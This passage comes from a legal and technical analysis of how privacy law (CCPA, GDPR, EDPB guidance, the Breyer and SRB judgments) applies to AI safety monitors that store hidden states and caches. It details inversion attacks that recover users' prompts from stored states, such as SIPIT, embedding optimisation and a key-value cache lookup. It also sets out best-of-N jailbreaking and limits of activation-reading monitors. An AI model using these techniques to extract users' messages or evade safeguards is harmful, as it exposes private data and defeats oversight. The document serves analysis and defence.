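- roughly how many consumers it affects
- who receives the data

An operator that stores whole layers would have to explain in writing why a score is not enough. It must also identify possible harms and the safeguards it plans to use. The suggested safeguards include differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change what a business releases, and trusted execution environments, which isolate a computation from the machine's operator. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. Businesses must file an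 attestation and a summary by 1 April 2028 for assessments they conduct in 2026 and 2027. The agency or the attorney general can demand the full report at any time, and the business has 30 days to supply it.

A business must have a cybersecurity audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data, or if it is above the revenue threshold and processes the data of at least 250,000 consumers a year or the sensitive data of at least 50,000. For companies with more than $100 million in revenue, the first audit covers 2027 and the report is due on 1 April 2028. Smaller companies have until 2029 or 2030. Where relevant, auditors must examine encryption, access controls, logs, disposal and the inventory of where the business keeps personal information. If the inventory listed chat logs but omitted caches on a separate storage system, the auditor would need to report the omission.

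The rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027 and will not cover most monitors. They cover technology that replaces human judgement in decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare, so they do not apply to suspending a chatbot account. They would cover dismissing an employee solely because a monitor flagged the employee's prompts, and the employer would have to give the employee advance notice, an explanation on request, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the monitor's score reviews it with the other evidence and has the authority to decide differently.

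### How California differs from the GDPR

California lets a business process personal information without a legal basis for each act of processing, as long as it follows the rules on notice, purpose and necessity. The business needs consent only for purposes outside those rules. The provider can therefore run a monitor on a message about someone's health without first finding an exception for health data, a step that was the hardest part of monitoring under the GDPR.

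Unlike the GDPR, the CCPA also doesn't restrict international transfers. The provider can store the Californian's states in Dublin or Singapore, but it still has its CCPA duties and recipients still need suitable contracts. A 2025 federal rule restricts bulk transfers of Americans' health data to certain countries, including China.

California's law provides for security more explicitly than the GDPR does. The CCPA lists it as a permitted business purpose and allows for it in the rules on deletion, and the regulations allow for it in the rules on service providers and sensitive data. A GDPR controller has to justify the same monitoring under the legitimate-interest test. The difference is smaller in practice, because California also requires the operator to show that each use is necessary and proportionate.

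The GDPR has much larger maximum fines, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California's are about $2,700 per violation, or $8,000 for intentional violations and those involving children, though they could add up quickly if a regulator counted each affected consumer separately. Privacy World's *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025) reports one recent total. Consumers can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches, whereas the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone harmed by an infringement. The CCPA's breach provision covers some unencrypted medical information. Stolen hidden states would be hard to classify under it, because they are unencrypted but unreadable to people.

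### A user asks for deletion

Suppose the Californian asks the provider's own chatbot how many tablets would be dangerous, and a probe flags the message. The provider holds the text, one layer of hidden states, the key-value cache, a score and an alert. It has also copied the hidden states into a training set for its next probe. On 1 March the user logs in and asks the provider to delete everything. The provider has until 15 April to respond, or until 30 May if it explains why it needs longer.

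The right to deletion covers personal information that the business collected from the consumer. The provider has a serious argument that this excludes the score, which is an inference it generated itself from the text it collected. The same argument is weak for the states. If the user's message exists in the cache as well as in the text file, as AB 1008 suggests it can, the provider collected that information from the user, whichever file now holds it.

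The provider's better argument is the security exception in section 1798.105(d). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Sec. 5. Consumers' Right to Delete Personal Information*, a business may keep information where this is reasonably necessary and proportionate to help ensure "security and integrity". The statute defines that term to include resisting malicious or illegal actions and ensuring people's physical safety, so the exception covers an alert about a possible poisoning. It would not obviously cover a probe that checks whether the model is telling the truth, although a separate exception for debugging might.

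If a reviewer is still investigating on 1 March, the provider can keep the text and the alert until the reviewer decides. Unless the provider is about to retire the model, it can recompute the hidden states from the text, so it would struggle to justify keeping them too. The cache exists only to save computation, so the provider has to delete it. If the reviewer has already dismissed the alert as a false alarm, the investigation no longer justifies keeping the text either. The provider might have another reason to keep evidence if it had to report an incident under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

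The copy in the training set is the most open to dispute. The provider can point out that the set would lose its most useful entries if everyone the monitor wrongly flagged asked for deletion. But a single user's states will rarely make much difference among thousands, so it is hard to call them necessary. The regulations let the provider deidentify the states instead of erasing them, as long as the states then meet the conditions for deidentified data.

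If the provider refuses part of the request, it must explain why in detail, delete everything else and use what it keeps only for the purpose that justified keeping it. Text kept for the investigation therefore cannot go into the training set. The provider must also pass the deletion request on to its cloud host. The provider can wait to delete data from a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a sale, disclosure or commercial purpose. A copy of the states could thus remain on an unopened backup long after the user has received confirmation of the deletion.

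## The view that a stored internal state is the user's text

A forgotten backup of a user's hidden states is a much more serious problem if whoever finds it can recover the user's message. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". In their view, a company that stores, caches or transmits hidden states is handling the user's verbatim text and should have the same data-protection duties as for prompts. By that reasoning, a provider that deleted the user's message but kept the hidden states would still be storing the user's text.

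Nikolaou and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued that a trained model's parameters are not personal data because training turns texts into abstract mathematical representations. They reply that this reasoning covers only training data, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

Their case rests on a proof that different prompts produce different states and an algorithm that works back from the states to the prompt.

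### Why two prompts do not share a state

Many researchers had assumed that language models lose information about the prompt as they process it. The normalisation step in each layer, for example, rescales every row of numbers to a standard size, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) come out practically identical. If such losses gave two prompts the same hidden state, nobody could tell from that state which one the user had typed.

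Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the function from a prompt to its last token's final hidden state is injective, meaning that different prompts never produce the same state. There are finitely many possible prompts, because each is a sequence from a fixed vocabulary with a maximum length, and two would produce the same state only if the model's weights happened to have exactly the values needed. The result holds even though normalisation can turn two arbitrary rows of numbers into the same row.

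The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the model's weights θ as the variable. Let r(s; θ) be the last token's final hidden state. The squared distance between the two states is

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide exactly when D is zero. The model consists of operations such as addition, multiplication, exponentials and smooth activation functions. All of these are real-analytic, which means that near any point a power series reproduces them exactly. Combining real-analytic functions gives another one, so D is real-analytic too.

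A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or has zeros of measure zero, meaning that they take up no volume, just as a curve takes up no area on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different internal states rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in the last token, one can switch off everything except the embeddings and give the two tokens different rows. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first difference to the last position. The weights that cause a collision therefore have measure zero. With a single weight θ, for example, D might be (θ − 3)², which is zero only at θ = 3. Developers start training from random weights, drawn for example from a bell curve, and the chance of drawing exactly 3 is zero.

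The chance of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps, provided the step sizes are between 0 and 1. Each step of gradient descent replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This update is also real-analytic. It can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. Because there are only finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once.

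The theorem has exceptions. Someone could engineer a collision by giving two tokens identical embeddings. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. It assumes smooth components too, but some large models contain hard switches that send each token to a few of many sub-networks, and these would need an extra argument.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore looked for collisions in real models, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared the last-token states of every pair of 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and public code, about 5 billion pairs in all, and found no collisions. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.129 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. For two small models, they also added each token in the vocabulary to the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no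 collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. Rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits did not cause any either.

The fact that different texts produce different internal states does not by itself make the text readable from a state. A cryptographic hash, a short code that software computes from a file, also differs for practically every text, but nobody can read the text from the code. The legal argument therefore depends more on the algorithm that recovers the text than on the theorem that the states differ.

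### SIPIT recovers the text one token at a time

The algorithm, SIPIT, relies on these models processing text from left to right. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker who knows the beginning of a prompt has only one unknown token to find at each step.

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt "a b". The attacker has the model and the two stored states. The attacker runs the model on a, b and c separately and finds that only a produces the first state. The attacker then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and finds that "a b" produces the second state. Recovering the prompt takes at most six trials.

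With a real vocabulary, the number of trials is at most the prompt's length times the vocabulary size. For the patient's message, that is 4,112 × 128,000, or about 526 million. Trying whole messages instead would be infeasible, because the number of possible messages of that length has about 21,000 digits.

SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials than the maximum because it uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first. In the main test, Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, of which 90 were meaningful sentences and 10 were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every prompt exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour per prompt.

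GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and is about 65 times smaller than the clinic's model. There is less evidence for larger models. SIPIT was tested on 50 prompts of ten tokens each, using versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. It again recovered everything, but the Llama prompts took about nine minutes each. At the same speed per token, the patient's message would take about two and a half days on one graphics processor. Someone who badly wanted that message could easily run a processor for that long. Recovering 10,000 such messages would take about 70 years of processor time, although better engineering would probably reduce this a lot.

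Stored states may also differ slightly from the originals because of rounding or deliberate noise. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that SIPIT can still recover the prompt if the errors are small enough. For a given beginning of the prompt, let Δ be the smallest distance between the states of any two possible next tokens. If the error in the stored state is less than Δ/2, the correct token is still the closest match, and if this holds at every position, SIPIT recovers the whole prompt. For instance, when Δ is 0.2, SIPIT tolerates any error below 0.1. Larger errors may still leave the correct token closest, but this is not guaranteed, so the theorem does not establish how much noise would prevent recovery.

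SIPIT works on hidden states, but providers more often keep key-value caches, which Nikolaou and colleagues mention as a possible source of leaks. A complete cache may be even easier to turn back into text. In the first layer, the model computes each value vector from a single token's embedding. An attacker with the weights could compute this vector once for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, then identify the user's tokens by looking up the cached vectors in that list.

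### Which words survive

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested another attack on GPT-2 Small. Their program starts with an arbitrary embedding and adjusts it until the model's last-layer state approaches the stored one. It then looks for a real token near the adjusted embedding. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts from web pages when it searched the 2,000 nearest tokens, and 97.5% when it searched 10,000 and could take twice as many steps. Like SIPIT, it needs the model's weights. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster.

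The slower attack most often failed on "the", "and", "of" and commas, because the embeddings of common words lie close together. It recovered names, technical terms and digits much more easily. In the patient's message, it would be more likely to miss an "and" than the name of a drug or the dose.

The attacker can also check the result without seeing the original, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing the new states with the stored ones. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten billion times larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. A provider therefore could not argue that a reconstruction is an unverifiable guess. Słowikowski and Majewski conclude that last-layer states are as sensitive as the original text, though they tested only one small model and ten-token English prompts.

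### Longer prompts, with and without the weights

Dong and colleagues tested prompts as long as the patient's. They distinguish between attackers who have the model's weights and attackers who do not. A server that runs part of the model may have the weights. The researchers assume that an outside safety auditor receives hidden states but not the weights.

Their best-known result assumes an attacker who has the model's weights. They reconstructed the 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token F1 score of 86.88. This score combines the share of original tokens that appear in the reconstruction with the share of reconstructed tokens that appear in the original, and a perfect match scores 100.

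The attack represents each unknown embedding as a mixture of 4,096 basis vectors rather than choosing among 128,000 tokens at each position. It adjusts the mixtures until the model produces the stored states, then replaces each embedding with that of the nearest real token. All of the long Llama-3 prompts came back with errors. Some errors were stray fragments of text, and others were near-synonyms, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

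Dong and colleagues tried two attacks that don't require the target model's weights. In the first, the attacker works out which open model the target is based on, trains a copy to produce similar states and attacks the copy. In the second, the attacker sends their own texts through the target, collects the resulting states and trains a separate model to translate states into text. The table gives average scores under the best settings. All are for states from the middle layer, except possibly the scores for short instructions.

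| Attack | Weights needed | Target model | Prompts | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted embeddings | yes | Llama-3-8B | long health messages | 96.7 to 97.9 |
| Adjusted embeddings | yes | Llama-3-8B | long coding tasks | 92.1 to 94.5 |
| Trained copy | no | medical version of Llama-3-8B | long mental-health messages | 43.4 |
| Trained copy | no | Llama-3.1-8B | long mental-health messages | 30.8 |
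| Trained translator | no | Llama-3.1-8B | short instructions | 96.9 |
| Trained translator | no | Llama-3.3-70B | long mental-health messages | 90.8 |
| Trained translator | no | Llama-3.3-70B | long coding tasks | 60.4 |

Attackers without the weights generally do worse on long prompts, but the translator's results depend heavily on its training data. Its training texts were general-purpose, and they resemble messages about mental health more than coding tasks. An auditor for the clinic would know that the messages are medical and could train a translator on medical texts.

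Withholding the weights would also be pointless in the clinic's case, because anyone can download Llama-3-8B. The auditor would only need to know which model the provider uses, and even that may not be secret. Dong and colleagues trained detectors that identified from the states, with almost perfect accuracy, whether a model belonged to the Llama-2, Llama-3 or Qwen2.5 family. None of the four defences they tried stopped the attacks without badly damaging the model's usefulness.

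### Tools that put internal states into words

Safety researchers are also building tools to read internal states as part of their ordinary work. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one that Anthropic developed for its Claude models. It consists of two language models. One receives a single hidden state and writes a description of it in English. The other sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

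‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the hidden state, z the description and AR(z) the second model's reconstruction. If a description leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers, so the first model learns to include it. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the states.

SIPIT needs the states of every token in the prompt, but this tool can describe a single one. It returns a summary, not the user's words, and the summary may contain things the user never wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the model can infer them from context. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker before the message contained any plausible clue. The researchers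 traced the behaviour to faulty training data.

A stored state can contain a guess about a person as well as the person's text. A wrong guess can still be personal data, and a guess about someone's native language may come close to one about ethnic origin, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects. In that case, calling the state "the prompt in disguise" if anything understates what it contains, although anyone with the text and the model can reproduce the guess.

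Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect internal states directly. Anthropic's newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. If companies build such monitors on tools that put states into words, their safety staff will be able to learn about users from stored states without doing anything that resembles an attack. The descriptions are also records themselves, and an alert that includes one sends content along with the safety signal.

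The descriptions are often wrong about details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool was more reliable on general themes, and that its claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested such descriptions on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Monitors that read the descriptions could identify which conversation a state came from, but they could barely tell a true account of that conversation from fluent false ones. Monitors that read the transcript could almost always tell them apart. This result is disappointing for safety and only partly reassuring for privacy, because someone could still use the descriptions to connect an unlabelled state to a known conversation. If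 the clinic's provider saved the descriptions, a patient's file might also list an illness that the tool had made up.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, developed improved versions of these tools that combine information from several layers and tokens and produce fewer false claims. However, longer training worsened the results on some of their auditing tests.

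### From "recoverable" to "personal data"

Nikolaou and colleagues have a strong case when a provider keeps every token's state from one layer and also has the weights, as the clinic's provider does. Such a provider can recover the message whenever it chooses to run the computation. Deleting the text but keeping the states only makes the message inconvenient to read, and it would be odd if that ended the provider's duties to the patient.

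Text that can be recovered from an internal state is not always personal data. An anonymous question about train times may concern no identifiable person, and in that case neither do the states it produces. It is therefore too broad to claim that hidden states are always personal data, but this objection does not refute the demand that states be treated the same way as the text.

A stored state can be personal data even if nobody can reconstruct the user's text from it. If the provider files the state under a patient's account number, for example, it probably relates to that patient. In many disputes, how the state is labeled may matter more than whether the text can be recovered.

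The argument also weakens when a monitor saves less than a full layer. If it saves only the states for a suspicious passage in the middle of a message, SIPIT cannot start because it requires the preceding text. If it saves only the last token's final state, the theorem still guarantees that only one prompt could have produced that state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding that prompt efficiently to future work.

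However, a single state can reveal a predictable prompt. Suppose the clinic's software sends the model a standard sentence containing a patient's name and a positive or negative HIV result. For 10,000 patients, there are only 20,000 possible sentences. Anyone with the weights, the template and the patient list could run them all and see which one reproduces the stored state. The patient's 4,112-token account of symptoms can't be recovered this way because there are too many possible texts to try. Whether a stored state reveals the prompt may therefore depend on how predictable the prompt is, which makes it hard to classify stored states by format alone.

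The remaining difficulty is that anyone can read text, but only someone with the right tools can read a state. Someone who steals a proprietary model's states but not its weights cannot run SIPIT. This difference could matter in law because the GDPR takes account of the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. Supporters of equal treatment can reply that weights sometimes leak and attacks improve, so states that are safe when a provider stores them may be readable two years later.

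If a provider retires a proprietary model and destroys every copy of its weights, even the provider can no longer run SIPIT on the old states. This resembles deleting the key to an encrypted file, although a translator trained beforehand might still work. Destroying the provider's copy of an open model such as Llama-3-8B would not prevent anyone from running SIPIT, because the weights are available elsewhere.

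## The view that legal status depends on who holds the state

Nikolaou and colleagues base their argument on what a hidden state contains. Under the competing view, which lawyers call the relative approach, a state's legal status depends on who holds it and what that holder can find out. The Court of Justice has largely adopted the relative approach, with a limit that affects anyone who exports states.

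### Recital 26 and the *Breyer* case

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used "either by the controller or by another person" to identify them, in light of objective factors such as cost, time and available technology. The words "another person" can be read in two ways. On the absolute reading, data is personal for everyone if anyone at all can identify the person. On the relative reading, other people's knowledge counts only if the holder could realistically use it.

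The Court faced this choice in *Breyer* (2016). Patrick Breyer, a member of the German Pirate Party, challenged the storage of visitors' IP addresses by government websites. The addresses were dynamic, meaning that they changed with each new connection (CMS, *Are dynamic IP addresses personal data?*). The websites could not identify a visitor from an address, but the visitor's internet provider could. The case arose under the GDPR's predecessor. A recital in that law, quoted by the Court of Justice of the EU (2016), referred even more broadly to "any other person".

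The Court nevertheless looked at what the website operator could do. According to the summary in *Breyer case of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the address is personal data for the operator if the operator has legal means to obtain the identifying information from the internet provider. Germany seemed to provide such means, because after a cyberattack an operator could go to the authorities, who could get the visitor's name. A means does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

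A holder can therefore have personal data without having the name, as long as it has a way to get the name, even indirectly. An AI provider that keeps flagged states so that it can report a suspected poisoning to the police may be able to get the name in much the same way as the German websites. It would not necessarily have to delete the states. According to the Court's press release, *The operator of a website may have a legitimate interest in storing* (2016), protection against cyberattacks can justify keeping visitors' personal data.

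### The *SRB* case and the duty to inform

The Court of Justice of the EU developed the approach in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a dispute that followed a bank's failure. In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, wrote down the shares and some of the debt of Spain's Banco Popular and had the bank sold. It later asked the people who had lost money to comment on whether they should receive compensation. According to the judgment, 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments, most of them duplicates. The SRB sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had carried out a valuation for it. Each comment had a random 33-digit code, which only the SRB could use to look up the author.

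Some of those affected complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The SRB replied that Deloitte had received no personal data. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023 because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the people who wrote the comments. In its pleading (EDPS, 2025), the EDPS called it "wholly artificial" to separate Deloitte's perspective from the SRB's, since both processed the comments for the same purpose.

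In September 2025 the Court of Justice set the General Court's judgment aside but did not adopt the absolute reading. It held that a person's opinions are personal data about that person, and that pseudonymised data can be personal for the controller even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. It also accepted that pseudonymisation may, depending on the circumstances, make the data anonymous for the recipient. MLex quotes EDPB chair Talus as saying that the approach to personal data used to be "absolute" and is now "more relative".

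The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. As eucrim summarises the judgment, this duty applies when the controller collects the data, so whether the data is personal depends on the controller's perspective. The SRB should have told people about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte, and it sent the case back to the General Court.

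The judgment interprets the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court reads that regulation and the GDPR in the same way. Therefore, if the clinic plans to have hidden states sent to an outside auditor, it must tell patients when they write, even if the auditor could not identify them. The clinic may name a category of recipient rather than a company. The rule applies less clearly when the provider, rather than the clinic, decides on the audit, because the provider receives the data from the clinic and not from patients. The reason for the rule still applies, since patients cannot easily object to a recipient they have not been told about.

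### Why the debate about trained weights does not settle the matter

Two regulators have dealt with a neighbouring problem, whether a trained language model contains personal data.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model's weights do not contain personal data. Training breaks texts into tokens and adjusts the weights to capture how tokens relate to one another. In the commissioner's view, the weights lack the link to a particular individual that the EU Court of Justice found in IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. A model may print a real person's name, but this alone does not prove that the weights contain a record about that person. On this view, people can't demand erasure from the weights, but they can still make demands about prompts and outputs.

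The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case. To claim that a model is anonymous, the developer must show that nobody is likely to extract personal data about people in the training set from the weights, or to obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Tests of the model's resistance to known attacks can serve as evidence.

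The commissioner's argument rests mainly on how a model represents text, while the EDPB's rests mainly on what someone can extract from the model. The EDPB's test is better, because a compressed file also contains no legible names, yet nobody thinks that makes it anonymous.

Neither position settles the legal status of a cached state. A cache comes from a single conversation, so it may well have the link to an individual that the commissioner found missing from weights. The commissioner also accepted that prompts can contain personal data. A provider that defends its cache as an "abstract mathematical representation" is therefore applying the commissioner's conclusion about weights without the reasoning that supported it.

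The EDPB's test could be adapted to cached states, but the opinion concerns people whose data was used for training. A model might never repeat a training document and still produce states from which someone could recover a message a patient sent to it. The opinion also predates *SRB* by nine months and does not settle whose means of identifying people count after one organisation passes a state to another.

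### Four holders of the same file

The EDPB applies the relative approach in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, whose public consultation closed on 30 October 2026. It recommends checking whether someone could isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. If none of this is possible, the data is anonymous; otherwise the holder has to investigate further. Re-identification is generally easier when a dataset has a separate record for each person, with many dimensions and fine detail. The patient's hidden states fit this description, with nearly 17 million numbers from one layer for a single message. Whether they count as anonymous therefore depends on what the holder can do with them.

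For a provider that holds both the weights and the account records, the states are personal data, because the account records show whose they are without any need for inversion. Replacing the account number with a random one would not change this if the provider still used the new number to recognise the patient. In one of the EDPB's examples, an advertising company never learns anyone's name but uses pseudonyms to follow people across websites and choose their adverts. The EDPB considers those people identified, because the company can tell them apart and treat them differently. A provider that counts alerts under a random user number and blocks the user after the third alert does much the same.

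To cut the link between the stored states and the account, a provider must delete the account number, the request number, the time and any log that would let it restore the link. It can still recover the message from the states because it has the weights. If the patient signed the message, the states are probably still personal data.

The provider might reply that inversion takes disproportionate effort. Recovering the patient's message with SIPIT would take two and a half days of processor time, or roughly $120 if a processor costs $2 an hour to rent. That is a small price for someone who wants to read the message. Recovering 10,000 such messages would cost about $1.2 million, which sounds more like disproportionate effort. However, the EDPB would treat the whole collection as personal data if even some of the people in it were identifiable, unless the provider handled their records separately.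 To do that, the provider would first have to find out which messages are signed.

A holder's promise never to run the attack would not help much. The EDPB warns against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change, and notes that outside circumstances may force a holder to identify someone. A holder would do better to remove names and other identifying details from the text, run the cleaned text through the model and keep only the resulting states. Deleting a name's row from the original file would not be enough, because later rows may still reflect the name.

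The relative approach makes the most difference for an independent auditor who receives states from a proprietary model, filed under random numbers, but can neither download the model nor send it text. The auditor has no obvious way to turn the states into words. Unless something else identifies the patient, the states are probably anonymous in the auditor's hands, although they remain personal data for the provider.

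Anonymity is easily lost if the provider also lets the auditor submit test prompts and returns the hidden states, because the auditor can use the pairs of prompts and states to train a translator, as Dong and colleagues did. This may also apply to an auditor with no machine-learning expertise, because the EDPB also counts techniques that a recipient could easily hire someone else to carry out. But an auditor who can test the model freely will probably do a better audit, so useful access conflicts with anonymity.

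The auditor's report can also affect whether the files count as personal data. In the EDPB's example, a hospital sends records to an independent institute, which never returns them. An auditor, however, might well return suspicious files to the provider for investigation. Because the provider can identify the patients, the EDPB would treat the files as personal data for that transfer and indirectly for the auditor as well. It bases this on *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel v Scania*, a 2023 judgment about vehicle identification numbers. The auditor could avoid this result by reporting only overall error rates.

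The clinic's model, Llama-3-8B, is open-weight, so an auditor can download the weights and has nearly the same technical means as the provider that cut the account link. If the message names the patient, the states are probably personal data for the auditor.

A message without a name may still be traceable. If the patient has posted the same account of her symptoms on a public forum, the auditor can run the post through the model and compare the results with the stored file, which takes one pass instead of days of inversion. A vague question about a sore throat, with no public copy, could be anonymous for the same auditor. But the auditor would have to recover the question to be sure, so it makes sense to treat the whole collection as personal data.

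### When a holder's means change

Critics can object that the relative approach makes protection depend on temporary facts. A proprietary model's weights may leak, its owner may publish them, or someone may train a better translator. The approach allows for such changes, because the data's legal status changes with the holder's means of identifying people. Under the EDPB's draft, data becomes personal again once the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, and the controller is then accountable for what it does with the data.

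An auditor's files might be anonymous in 2026 but become personal data in 2028 because the provider has published the weights of a retired model. The auditor would then need a legal basis, an exception for health data and a way to inform patients it cannot contact. The EDPB recommends reassessing the risk periodically, and LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper. Deleting the files when the audit ends would protect patients more reliably than repeated reassessment.

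Theft is harder to assess because the test normally assumes that people obey the law. The EDPB would drop this assumption given enough evidence of a concrete risk, such as weak security or earlier breaches. In one example, a media company wants to share data with a public authority but keeps the information needed to identify people on poorly protected servers. The data is anonymous for the law-abiding authority but not for hackers who could intercept it and also break into the servers, so the company decides to improve its security before sharing the data. By the same reasoning, the mere possibility that someone will steal a model's weights does not make every exported state personal data, though a provider with a record of break-ins would have a harder time dismissing the risk.

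A contract forbidding the auditor to attempt inversion is useful but does not by itself determine the legal status of the model state. California requires such a contract for deidentified data, whereas the EDPB treats contractual terms only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them.

### The proposed change to the definition

The European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus. Under its addition to Article 4(1), information would not necessarily be personal for everyone "merely because another entity can identify that natural person" (quoted in Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data under the GDPR*, 2026). It would not be personal for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use.

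The Commission's proposal also provided that data would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This would help the auditor who returns suspicious files to the provider, because under the EDPB's reading of the *Scania* judgment, returning the files makes them personal data for the auditor.

In a joint statement in February 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, which the EDPS said would depart from the Court's case law and significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The objection is strongest against the provision on later recipients. It is weaker against the idea that data can be personal for one organisation and not for another, which is hard to distinguish from *SRB*.

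The Council, which represents the member states, soon opposed the change. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that a draft dated 20 February removed it. An explanatory note from April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), attributes the deletion to a majority of national delegations. The note instead proposes a new Article 29a, which would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text. The EDPB would also have to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents anyone but the controller from identifying a person.

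Supporters of the Commission's reform have reason to be disappointed with this solution, since it leaves the question to a body that opposed the new definition. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything" and that, without institutional reform, they would interpret new exemptions just as narrowly. But an EDPB opinion could deal with technical details, such as access to a model's weights, that a one-sentence definition cannot.

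White reports that the Council kept the current definition in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament has yet to settle its position, and two of its committees share responsibility for the file. *Ranking*, by noyb, the privacy group that Schrems founded, analyses more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules. As of December 2026 the Digital Omnibus remains a proposal, and the Commission's definition could still return in the final negotiations. For now, an auditor who wants to treat hidden states as anonymous has to rely on the existing definition, the *SRB* judgment and draft guidelines that the EDPB may still revise.

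## The view that safety monitoring needs a period of retention

A provider could avoid most of these legal questions by reading each internal state in memory and deleting everything once it has sent the reply. The main argument against this is that some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests, which requires keeping data from earlier ones. Anthropic acted on this argument in June 2026, when it began to require that prompts and replies for its most capable models be kept for 30 days. The rule applied even to business customers with zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's contractual promise not to keep prompts and replies after processing a request.

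### What a monitor misses when it forgets

In an attack called best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 ≈ 92%.

When someone tries many variations of an attack, the one that succeeds is one the safeguards did not detect, so checking it again on its own is unlikely to help. A monitor with access to the earlier attempts can find hundreds of near-copies from one account, and the provider can suspend the account before the attack works.

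Weak evidence also adds up. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to someone preparing a cyberattack, and an attacker is twice as likely as an ordinary user to send requests of a certain kind. If the requests are independent of one another, each one doubles the odds that the account belongs to an attacker:

odds after n requests ≈ 2ⁿ / 100,000

The probability is about 1 in 50,000 after one request, too low for anyone to act on, and about 91% after 20. If a monitor retains nothing between requests, its estimate stays at about 1 in 50,000.

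However, real requests are not independent. A security consultant may send such requests all day for legitimate reasons, and would soon reach the same odds as the attacker. To tell the two apart, a reviewer would probably need the text of the requests.

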